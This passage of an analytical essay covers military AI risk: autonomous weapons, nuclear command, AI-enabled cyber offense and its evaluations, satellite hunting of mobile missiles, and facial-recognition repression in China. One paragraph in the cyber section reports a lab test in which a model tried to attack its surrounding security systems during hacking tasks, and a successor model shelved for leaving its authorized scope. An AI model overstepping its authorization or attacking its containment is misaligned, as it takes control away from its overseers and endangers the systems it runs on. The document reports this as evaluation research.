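Since at least the 1980s, warships and air-defense batteries have had modes in which the computer fires on incoming missiles by itself once people have switched it on. Scharre says there have been few accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns, but that militaries have rarely used these modes in combat, so there has been little opportunity for accidents. These systems mostly defend one place against objects coming straight at it, while a swarm that searches for targets over enemy territory will encounter many more ambiguous objects.

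Scharre also denies that military competition in AI is an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) he argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that states are adopting it across their economies as well as their armed forces. If he is right, the narrow race is less intense than news coverage makes it seem, though a ban on general AI could intensify it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues are more worried. They argue that nobody knows how much AI weapons will change warfare, so governments invest heavily for fear of falling behind and may even look for conflicts in which to test the weapons. Scharre thinks that how militaries behave matters more than whether their competition is called an arms race. Armies that believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing, much as the teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

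Accurate weapons could also spare civilians. A drone that recognizes a tank can destroy it with a small charge, where artillery might flatten the street. But precision helps civilians only if the weapon's users want to spare them and know whom they are hitting. Small drones with cameras are very precise, yet UN monitors found that in January 2025 they caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine than any other weapon. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers sometimes spent about twenty seconds checking a target suggested by Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli military disputes that account and says its analysts check targets independently.

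We can learn less from the war in Ukraine about machine-speed escalation. Scharre describes tens of thousands of drones at the front, most under remote control and few if any working together. But Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, reportedly has software that can select targets, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Ukraine's Saker Scout among AI systems already in use. The Turkish outlet Anews points out that public information often doesn't show how much a person had to do with a particular attack. The two armies were also already at war when these weapons arrived, so the fighting could show how reliable the weapons are, but not whether they would turn a tense peace into a war.

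### Nuclear pledges and incident channels

Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons would remove the worst outcome of a flash war without restricting drones. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Supporters of such pledges usually cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Petrov thought the chance of a real attack was about even. But he knew that the system was new, he did not see why the United States would attack with only five missiles, and the radar stations had detected nothing. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, for reasons that a program using only the satellite data could not have considered.

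Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, suggests that a modern language model might have had them, since it can draw on a good deal of information about how nuclear attacks are likely to unfold. If so, a ban on general AI would keep early-warning systems from using one kind of software that might flag an implausible alarm. The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found is a strong reason not to give such a model the final decision, but it could still alert an officer to something odd. Scharre sees a legitimate role for AI in nuclear warning if it gives leaders more time and better information.

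The pledges cover the decision to fire but not the warnings and advice that lead up to it. A president with ten minutes to decide may depend on software as heavily as the Patriot crew did. Inspectors can't easily check whether governments keep the pledges either. Still, governments can readily make them because they don't have to give up any weapons.

Militaries can also agree on how their machines should behave when they meet. CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game about uncrewed ships and aircraft. Breaking Defense reports that the participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for such craft even if China refuses to follow them, or agrees and then cheats.

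The model of automated replies shows why this could work. If every attack provokes 1.2 replies on average, two rounds multiply the number of attacks by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If only one side lowers its average to 0.6 replies, two rounds multiply the number by 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the exchange dies out. The restrained side would have to absorb some attacks without answering, roughly as Japan and the United States did in RAND's game, but it would not need a treaty or inspections.

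Once people are involved, they need a way to tell each other that an attack was a mistake. Axios reported that in September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on AI. Such a channel would be too slow to stop the first exchange of fire between drone boats, but it could help prevent the fighting from resuming an hour later. It would help only if the other side answered. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

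### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026, for a review conference held every five years. In a joint statement beforehand, Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups urged them to spend one year negotiating a binding agreement. A group of government experts had already listed elements that the agreement could contain.

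The conference instead gave the experts two more years. They are to develop an "instrument" during 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block what most others want. The United States and Russia reportedly opposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement now.

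Jeremy Stone's objection to settling for a narrow ban applies only if a wider one is within reach. Diplomats have tried for more than ten years to get binding limits on autonomous weapons, and two of the most important military powers still oppose negotiating them. Supporters could turn to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, but a treaty without the major powers would do little to restrain their rivalry. A ban on general AI that waited for a ban on autonomous weapons would probably make no progress for at least the next two years.

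Even a successful agreement might not address flash war. The experts' mandate centers on international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit suffering in war, although it allows other measures. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that target people directly. The first ban could prevent some accidents, but the second would not stop two drone boats with no one aboard from sinking each other, which is how a flash war might begin. An agreement on escalation would also have to cover when weapons may return fire and how far a reply may spread, and armies tend to keep such rules secret.

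## Cyber offense: restrained rivalry or uncontrolled damage

Autonomous weapons are too new for anyone to know whether they would turn a tense peace into a war. But states have been hacking one another for decades and have usually reacted calmly, which is the best argument for leaving cyber offense open to competition.

### Restraint after cyberattacks

States hack one another more often and more aggressively than they used to, but according to Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, this conflict has not yet escalated out of cyberspace. Two studies reported in *The Cybersecurity 202* (Marks, 2019) found that within a single dispute, states rarely answer a hack with a bigger one. The closest case to escalation out of cyberspace came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, but Israel and Hamas were already exchanging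 rockets and air strikes.

Public opinion may be part of the reason. Sarah Kreps, who made the case for a quick AI race, and Jacquelyn Schneider ran survey experiments in which Americans read about attacks that did equal harm by different means. *Responding to Uncertainty* cites their finding that people were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack. Good Authority, a political science website, reports that when a hypothetical attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent supported retaliatory air strikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 percent if it was conventional and 62 percent if it was nuclear. It isn't clear why, since people seem to react to cyberterrorism much as they do to conventional terrorism.

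Still, 42 percent is a lot of support for bombing another country. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans preferred to retaliate in kind but became more willing to escalate as deaths and economic damage increased. No real cyberattack has killed thousands of people, so governments have not yet faced the situation in the survey.

The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes crisis games and a survey of 800 people recruited online. About 52 percent of respondents chose to de-escalate, 30 percent wanted a minor diplomatic or economic response, and 18 percent wanted something more aggressive. In the games, players acting as Chinese leaders tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments. Neither group had to answer to voters or generals, but their choices match what governments have done.

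Healey and Singh list several reasons for this restraint. Most cyber operations kill nobody, and victims can usually undo the effects. A leader under pressure to do something can order a hack instead of a missile strike. The most impressive operations also require a large organization to prepare for a long time, so few states can carry out many at once.

But the record comes mainly from decades in which the major cyber powers were not fighting one another. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) treats the calm as depending on circumstances and examines when cyber capabilities might start to make war more likely. Healey and Singh expect the danger to grow as serious crises between major powers become more common.

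### How NotPetya spread

On June 27, 2017, a program known as NotPetya began destroying data on computers in Ukraine and then in dozens of other countries. The United States and its allies blamed Russian military intelligence, which Russia denied. The damage spread in four steps:

1. The US National Security Agency had built a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. Somebody stole the tool, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organizations had not installed it.
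2. The attackers took over the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program and used it to deliver NotPetya to the program's customers.
3. Once inside a network, NotPetya used the stolen tool to enter unprotected machines. It also collected passwords, which let it into machines whose owners had installed the fix.
4. Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine used the accounting program too, and their internal networks carried NotPetya abroad.

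NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying it could not recover the data. Merck, an American drug company, lost about $870 million, FedEx about $400 million and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. A White House estimate put the total above $10 billion. The program also disabled computers at hospitals in Ukraine and the United States and hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

NotPetya is good evidence that a cyberattack can do enormous damage to countries that have no part in a conflict. The response to it is also good evidence of restraint. The United States and Britain took nearly eight months to blame Russia publicly, and the United States responded with sanctions and later with criminal charges. Neither country launched a military strike, but the response might have been different if the attack had killed hundreds of hospital patients, and the attackers could not be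 sure that it wouldn't.

The attack did not need AI. AI could make such accidents more common by finding more flaws like the one the stolen tool exploited, since a flaw in widely used software exposes every organization that runs it. AI could also make attacks more selective. Stuxnet, the program that the United States and Israel reportedly built to wreck Iranian centrifuges, infected computers in many countries but did little harm outside Iran because it acted only on equipment that matched its target. An agent that could distinguish a power station from a hospital might be safer than a program that spreads blindly, as long as it kept to its assignment.

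It is hard to guarantee that AI models used for cyber offense will stay within their authorized scope. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test to see whether models given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without the company's usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI later shelved Astra's successor because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

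### More operations and less time

Preparing a cyber operation now takes a large team, which is one of the main limits on cyber conflict. If AI does that preparation, the limit will disappear and states could run far more operations at the same time. A good record over a few hundred operations is weak evidence of what would happen over thousands.

Suppose historians had counted 300 serious operations, none of which led to war. With 95 percent confidence, that would rule out only a risk above about 1 percent per operation. If the true risk were 0.1 percent and each operation were independent, the chance of at least one war from 300 operations would be:

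1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%

If each cyber operation independently had a 0.1 percent chance of starting a war, the first 300 would probably pass peacefully, but the chance of at least one war would rise to about 95 percent over 3,000 operations. These numbers are invented, and the average risk per operation might fall if most of the additional operations were trivial. It could also rise, because operations that coincide are easier to mistake for one coordinated attack.

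Governments also need time to find out who hacked them and why. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Officials assumed Iraq was responsible, but the intruders turned out to be teenagers from the United States, Israel and Canada. Investigators can take weeks to identify an attacker, and AI might help them do it faster. But if attackers speed up more than investigators do, leaders will have to decide how to respond with less information.

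Healey and Singh borrow two terms from control theory, the study of how systems respond to disturbances. Lag is the delay before a system responds, and gain is the size of the response relative to what caused it. They argue that long lags and high gain are most likely to turn a cyber conflict into a war. For example, a state might retaliate months after a secret operation, and the public on the other side would see only an unprovoked attack. Gain is much like the average number of replies in the model of automated weapons.

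However, leaders can often wait before responding to a hack. The United States could take months to respond to NotPetya because waiting did not make it more vulnerable, whereas a drone boat has seconds to react to an approaching boat. Leaders would lose much of this advantage if they let software launch counterattacks by itself, which could start a flash war. Waiting would also be hard if a hack seemed to threaten the forces they needed to defend themselves. *The Link between Cyberspace and Conflict* argues that the risk of escalation is greatest when cyber operations appear to affect a state's ability to fight, especially during a war, though its scenarios are hypothetical.

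### Intrusion into nuclear command

Nuclear command systems warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to the forces. Rivals have good reasons to break into them. Lindsay (2019) points out in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that intruders could collect intelligence in peacetime and help attack the nuclear forces in wartime. They might learn where mobile missiles are hidden, or delay a launch order.

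Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, describes three ways that a state could wrongly conclude that someone was attacking its nuclear forces:

- It might mistake spying for sabotage, because working out what a piece of hostile software does takes time, and spies and saboteurs can enter through the same flaw.
- Software aimed at conventional forces might spread by accident into a nuclear network.
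- It might blame its opponent in the current crisis for an intrusion by a third country.

In each case, the intruder might consider its operation fairly harmless. The second mistake is especially likely because some American satellites and communications links serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and Chinese and Russian ones may too. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute, says further mixing of conventional and nuclear systems appears inevitable.

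A state might even blame an opponent when nobody had hacked it. Suppose a command network breaks down for ordinary reasons on one day in 100, and a cyberattack would always cause a breakdown. If the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000, the probability that a breakdown means an attack is:

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

In a crisis, officers might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 20. The same breakdown would then raise that to about 84 percent, even though the equipment had done nothing unusual.

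Fear of hacking could also lead states to make their weapons less safe. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre describes the "always/never dilemma" of wanting a nuclear weapon to always work when the authorized leader orders its use and never work otherwise. Acton warns that a government worried about hackers might remove the electronic locks on its weapons, or let junior officers launch them if communications failed. Both steps would make retaliation more dependable but an unauthorized launch more likely.

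There is little evidence on how leaders would behave, and *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that far too much writing on the subject rests on unfounded hypotheses. The largest experiment, a wargame with 580 players described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), supports some of Acton's worries more than others. Fear of their own cyber weaknesses gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, though the weaknesses did encourage some to delegate or automate launch decisions. Overconfidence in their ability to hack the other side was more dangerous, because it encouraged attacks on the other side's nuclear forces.

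AI hacking tools could add to such overconfidence if generals assumed that tools with high test scores would work against a real nuclear command system. These tools might also let more states attempt such intrusions, making it harder to know whom to blame. Acton does not discuss AI, so these points are inferences from his argument.

### Whether offensive cyber tools can be narrow

Channeling assumes that a state can compete in hacking without building general agents. The best test results from 2026 came from general models, which casts doubt on that assumption.

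The UK government's AI Security Institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a model must complete 32 steps to take full control. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Mythos averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73 percent of the institute's separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

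A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By then, a model had also finished the institute's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

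| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts | 0 of 10 attempts |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | 0 of 10 attempts |

With only ten attempts, the difference between three successes and six could be luck. The simulations were also easier than a real attack because the models started with access to the network, nobody defended it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute says it can't be sure that Mythos could break into a well-defended system.

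In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI's evidence included expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

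OpenAI built Astra as a general model, not specially for hacking. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has ever deployed broadly. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that ordinary customers would get the model within days, while a small group of trusted testers would get its strongest cyber functions. OpenAI was therefore restricting who could use those functions, but they were part of the same model.

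Models' hacking and programming abilities are also improving at similar rates, which suggests a common source. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Using METR's data, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for ordinary software tasks. The similarity could be a coincidence, but finding flaws in software plainly requires much the same understanding as writing it.

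There is some evidence that narrower tools can work. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort showed small, cheap models the code containing flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. Fort is the chief scientist of AISLE, which sells AI security services and so has an interest in showing that customers don't need the most expensive models. All eight models he tested recognized one of the main flaws, but when he showed six of them a corrected version, only one reliably saw that the flaw was gone. He had also already found the right code for them, and he says the experiment does not show that they could carry out a complete attack. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes this report and a similar one, both of which leave open whether Mythos is better at building working attacks.

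Specialized training helps with some jobs. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* says that IBM's small security models matched or beat the largest general models on several tests. But its main example is a defensive task, matching reported bugs to known types of weakness. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE's own product combines leading commercial models with open models that AISLE has trained further on security work.

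A small model can still be general. Most of Fort's models were general language models that could also summarize a novel. Only gpt-oss-120B reliably recognized the corrected code, and training a model of that size from scratch would take about five times the computation that the MIRI draft allows.

A more limited, narrow cyber race is still possible. People planned Stuxnet and NotPetya without general agents, and states could keep competing that way, using specialized models to scan code or sort bugs. They could not easily get an agent that runs a whole operation by itself, because it would have to understand unfamiliar systems, write software and revise its plans, and these abilities together come close to the definition of a general agent. Nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated a specialized tool that does comparable work.

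The MIRI draft lets existing general models keep running and permits some further training, so armies would not have to go back to human hackers. States would therefore compete using the general models they already had, which could weaken the ban through leakage. They could still get more out of those models despite the limits on training. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos kept improving as it was given more computation during a test, up to the largest amount the institute tried.

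Even so, cyber offense might be less dangerous with a ban than without one. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold in two years, although the institute warns that its trend is not a forecast. A ban that held would prevent much of that growth.

### What defenders gain

The same models can find flaws so that programmers can fix them. Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos and up to $100 million in credits for this purpose. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. Some of the increase probably came from more spending on the search. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already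 checked.

Epoch AI finds a clearer advance in building attacks than in finding flaws. On an index of about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well models exploit flaws, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, denies any unexpected jump but agrees that today's models pose credible risks to infrastructure. If Epoch AI is right, defenders could get most of the benefit of AI from models much less capable than the most skilled attackers would want. A ban on larger models might then hinder defenders less than attackers.

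But defenders have to install the fixes. Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw three months before NotPetya, and the companies that suffered most could easily have paid for better security. Healey and Singh note that few organizations have the staff and technology to protect themselves reasonably well. AI could help by testing and installing fixes automatically, though a hospital cannot always restart its machines when a fix arrives.

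An offensive race would also give governments a reason to keep software flaws secret. A spy agency that finds a flaw can report it to the manufacturer or save it for an attack. The NSA chose to keep the one that NotPetya later exploited. AI could help agencies find many more. If both sides kept most of them secret, better tools for finding flaws would make everyone's computers less secure.

### Agreements to spare certain targets

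Governments have agreed that some targets should be off limits. In 2015, a group of UN experts from countries including the United States, Russia and China recommended that states not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. That December, hackers whom the United States later linked to Russian military intelligence cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting in eastern Ukraine, so Russia could dispute whether the peacetime rule applied.

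These rules are not binding. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, says no treaty halts cyber operations and states have a weak record of controlling information technology. Inspectors can count missiles but not hacking tools, and leaders feel less urgency about harm they can't see. The American and Chinese pledge in the MIRI appendix covers first attacks on power grids and healthcare networks, but would be about as hard to verify. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese hackers had entered the networks of energy and water companies to prepare for possible sabotage in a crisis. China denied it. A pledge not to attack would leave such access in place unless it also banned such preparation.

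An agreement without inspections can still change behavior. In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not hack to steal commercial secrets for their companies. Acton cites a 2018 American assessment that Chinese hacking had fallen in volume and mostly targeted defense contractors and technology firms. He concludes that China largely stopped hacking for commercial gain. But in November 2018 a senior NSA official said China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds, so any restraint may have been brief.

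Rules about targets do little to prevent accidents like NotPetya, which disabled an American hospital's computers without the attackers having to target the hospital. A promise not to release software that spreads by itself would address that danger more directly, and victims could often tell afterwards whether someone had broken the promise.

Nuclear command systems have the strongest case for exemption from cyberattack, because a mistake would harm both sides. Acton suggests that states agree not to hack one another's nuclear systems at all. Each would have to expect that the other might detect a violation and respond in kind. It would be difficult to define which systems are protected, since a satellite that carries nuclear orders may also direct conventional forces, and an opponent would want to attack it in a war. As a first step, states could assure one another that only a head of state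 or government may approve hacking a nuclear system.

States can also protect themselves without an agreement. The United States does not track the exact positions of its missile submarines on patrol, so a hacker who broke into its command networks could not find their locations there. Acton suggests that countries with land-based mobile missiles consider doing the same.

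## Surveillance: steadier deterrence, weaker deterrence and repression

Surveillance, the third permitted domain, can steady deterrence, weaken it or enable repression, depending on how it is used. A satellite picture of a missile base can show a rival that nobody is breaking a treaty, but it can also show the rival where to aim. Keeping a submarine's position out of computer networks protects it from hackers, but an enemy might still find it with sonar, satellites or underwater drones. When a government uses similar surveillance software on its own citizens, the chance of war may not change, but millions of people may be less free.

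### Observation as reassurance

In the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had helped show that it had only a few. That calmed American officials, but it also exposed Soviet weakness, which historians often count among Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

Each side used satellites to count the other's weapons under the 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defense, so both promised not to interfere with those satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. Silos took a long time to build, so either government would probably have noticed a large violation well before it mattered. Perkovich notes in *No Losers* that American satellites spotted an illegal Soviet radar station near Krasnoyarsk in 1983 and that Moscow eventually corrected the violation. He credits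 later treaties with making the rivalry more predictable.

Missiles on trucks were harder to count. The 1991 START treaty let each side ask the other, a few times a year, to display mobile launchers in the open at their bases, with the garage roofs slid back. Satellites could then count them. The launchers could drive away afterwards, so the other side learned how many there were but not where they would be in a war.

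Satellites now produce far more pictures than people can study, and narrow AI can flag the few that show a change. Physics Today's *Nuclear surveillance from space* (2022) describes how a graduate student combined frequent infrared images with radar data to watch North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear center. Arms Control Wonk's *SinpoSatBot Post Mortem* says an entire missile test is very hard to hide now that commercial satellites return to the same place more often than before. A ban on general AI would need similar tools. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies look for secret data centers partly by monitoring electricity use and tracking chip supplies.

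### Accuracy and hardened silos

A state can protect its nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened shelters or by hiding them. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is undermining both methods. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons, usually to stop it from retaliating.

*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press, 2023) reports that US missiles have become better at destroying silos. In the mid-1980s, the most advanced US ballistic missile typically landed 183 meters from its target. Better guidance and fuzes have since cut the effective distance to about 60 meters. Two Minuteman III warheads had about a 79 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96 percent chance today, even without counting the better fuzes. In an attack on 100 silos, the number expected to survive falls from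 21 to four.

Planners used to aim no more than two warheads at each silo, because the first explosions could destroy warheads that arrived later. Press says greater accuracy has largely solved this problem. If each warhead has an 80 percent chance of success and they fail independently, adding a third warhead per silo would cut the expected number of surviving silos from four in 100 to about one.

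Greater accuracy also allows smaller bombs. The distance at which an explosion can destroy a silo grows with the cube root of its power, so halving the miss distance lets an attacker use a bomb with one-eighth the power. A smaller bomb that explodes in the air may create little fallout. Press expects that conventional weapons will also become able to destroy many silos. Leaders might then be less reluctant to attack.

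This would also undermine equal nuclear cuts, a standard method of arms control. When two countries make such cuts, each loses some of the weapons it would need for a disarming strike. If conventional missiles can carry out that strike, the cuts leave fewer targets but do not limit the weapons that could hit them.

### The search for a mobile launcher

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, according to the Belfer Center. The United States now has drones that can circle outside a country's airspace for long periods, radar satellites that track moving vehicles, and ground sensors that detect vibration and radiation. Press thinks increases in computing power may matter most, because AI can find faint patterns in this data.

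An invented example shows how much these improvements could help. Suppose a satellite sees a launcher that can get 30 kilometers away from any point in an hour. If *v* is that speed and *t* is the time between the sighting and the moment a warhead arrives, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of:

π(*vt*)²

The delay *t* includes the interval before the next look, the time needed to analyze the picture and the missile's flight. Suppose each warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometers, so it covers about 28 square kilometers. In the worst case, just before the next look, the attacker would need at least this many warheads for one launcher:

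| Interval between looks | Analysis | Missile flight | Area to cover | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 57,000 km² | 2,025 |
| 3 hours | Seconds | 30 minutes | 35,000 km² | 1,225 |
| 30 minutes | Seconds | 30 minutes | 2,800 km² | 100 |
| None (continuous tracking) | Seconds | 30 minutes | 710 km² | 25 |
| None (continuous tracking) | Seconds | 10 minutes | 79 km² | 3 |

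Faster analysis alone helps an attacker little. Taking satellite pictures more often helps far more, and AI makes that worthwhile because people could never examine so many pictures in time. But even with perfect tracking, the target can move while the missile is in flight. A missile could correct its course if it received new information, but Press notes that American nuclear weapons generally do not depend on outside signals after launch, since an enemy might corrupt them. An attacker would therefore want missiles close to the target. This suggests that arms control could focus on missile bases near borders, because governments can count them but cannot easily tell what software a rival uses to read satellite pictures.

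The example leaves out factors that help each side. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which shrinks the area to search, but clouds, forests and tunnels may prevent the first sighting.

### Decoys, movement and concealment

The launcher's owner can respond by doubling its speed, which quadruples the area an attacker must cover, although some radars detect moving vehicles more easily. If the owner builds nine convincing decoys for every launcher, an attacker that cannot tell them apart needs ten times as many warheads. According to CSIS, North Korea keeps its mobile launchers in underground facilities, often in narrow mountain valleys. A tunnel hides a launcher well but cannot move, so a state that relies on tunnels has less need to hide its launchers but more need to harden the tunnels against attack.

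AI might detect decoys or help design better ones. Press acknowledges this dispute but says even the skeptics accept that governments will be less confident in their own forces. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats the missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together, so a lead by either side may not last. Lieber told Inside Science that North Korea would find countermeasures to whatever the United States developed.

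Submarines are a harder case because their owner may not know that they have become vulnerable. Press says that for periods of the Cold War the United States was tracking every Soviet submarine, and that the Soviet Union often did not know how it stood in that contest. He thinks it is unwise to assume that large metal objects like submarines will stay hidden forever. Quantum sensors might detect them in new ways. The technology is still at an early stage, but he reports that even skeptics expect fairly mature versions within about a decade.

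Destroying every launcher would still be very hard. An attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all, which supports Fearon's doubts about such a strike. Missile defenses might stop a few surviving weapons, but a leader who relied on those defenses would risk losing cities.

The prospect of a disarming strike can be dangerous even if the strike is unlikely to succeed, because governments that fear one may put their weapons on higher alert or build more of them. Perkovich says China is expanding its missile force partly so that more of it would survive an American attack. Better sensors can therefore set off a race to build more missiles, and Huntington considered races in quantity more dangerous than races in quality.

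Lieber and Press concluded in 2017 that the United States should improve its ability to attack enemy weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. That might give Washington more leverage in a crisis, but it would also give Beijing more to fear. Press's later work puts more emphasis on protecting a state's own forces. He recommends a mix of hardened and mobile forces, so that an attacker would have to solve several problems at once, and thinks a state could have a secure deterrent without a huge arsenal or a policy of launching on warning. He says nobody outside a few Pentagon offices can measure the present balance precisely, though it is shifting toward those trying to find the weapons.

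A ban on general AI would do little to change that direction, because software that finds launchers in images is a narrow system. Perkovich wants future agreements to cover capabilities that both threaten nuclear deterrents and can be monitored by governments. This software threatens deterrents, but governments can't monitor it.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Police can use facial recognition to match people in camera footage to names in a database. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether this helps a government suppress unrest. It uses 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, along with nearly three million government contracts. One contract, for the police in Heilongjiang province, required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

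Local police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how much a quantity usually varies), purchases in those months were about 0.20 standard deviations higher. Some other local change might have caused both, so the economists also looked only at unrest they could predict from the weather and from whether protests were happening elsewhere in China. The estimate was then 0.35 to 0.38, but the method involves some random choices, and the median across 100 repetitions was 0.24.

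Measuring whether the purchases worked was harder, since police buy the technology where they expect trouble. So the economists compared how places responded to weather that usually makes unrest more likely. Where police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where they also had more cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other parts of government, which suggests the result isn't simply due to some cities being richer or better run.

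These results do not mean that facial recognition prevents a quarter of all protests. The estimate for facial recognition alone is also somewhat uncertain, passing only a loose test of statistical significance in two of the four versions. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a later conference paper from August 2026, supports the main pattern. It combines 8.2 million street-view images with records of 136,330 protests and finds that cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone reduced protests only within about 200 meters and may have pushed some a few hundred meters away. The paper's explanation is that facial recognition lets the police identify organizers and act before a protest grows. The link between facial recognition and fewer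 protests is a correlation, so other differences between cities could account for some of it.

Repression by prediction has limits. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that a government must choose between missing real opponents and harassing innocent people, who may then turn against it. Suppose a city of one million has 100 protest organizers, and a system identifies 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. A government that did not mind punishing innocent people might still consider the system a success.

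### Exports of surveillance technology

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), the same economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found 1,636 international surveillance AI deals between 2008 and 2021, including 250 by Chinese companies and 215 by American companies. They compared these deals with trade in other advanced technologies, because China might simply sell more of everything to certain countries. By that comparison, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American sales showed no such pattern.

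Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, and their electoral institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time. Writing in the Taipei Times (2024), the economists treated the purchases and the deterioration as results of a government's attempt to gain more control, and did not say that the technology caused the deterioration. They also reported suggestive evidence that countries importing a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest were less likely to become mature democracies than similar countries that imported little.

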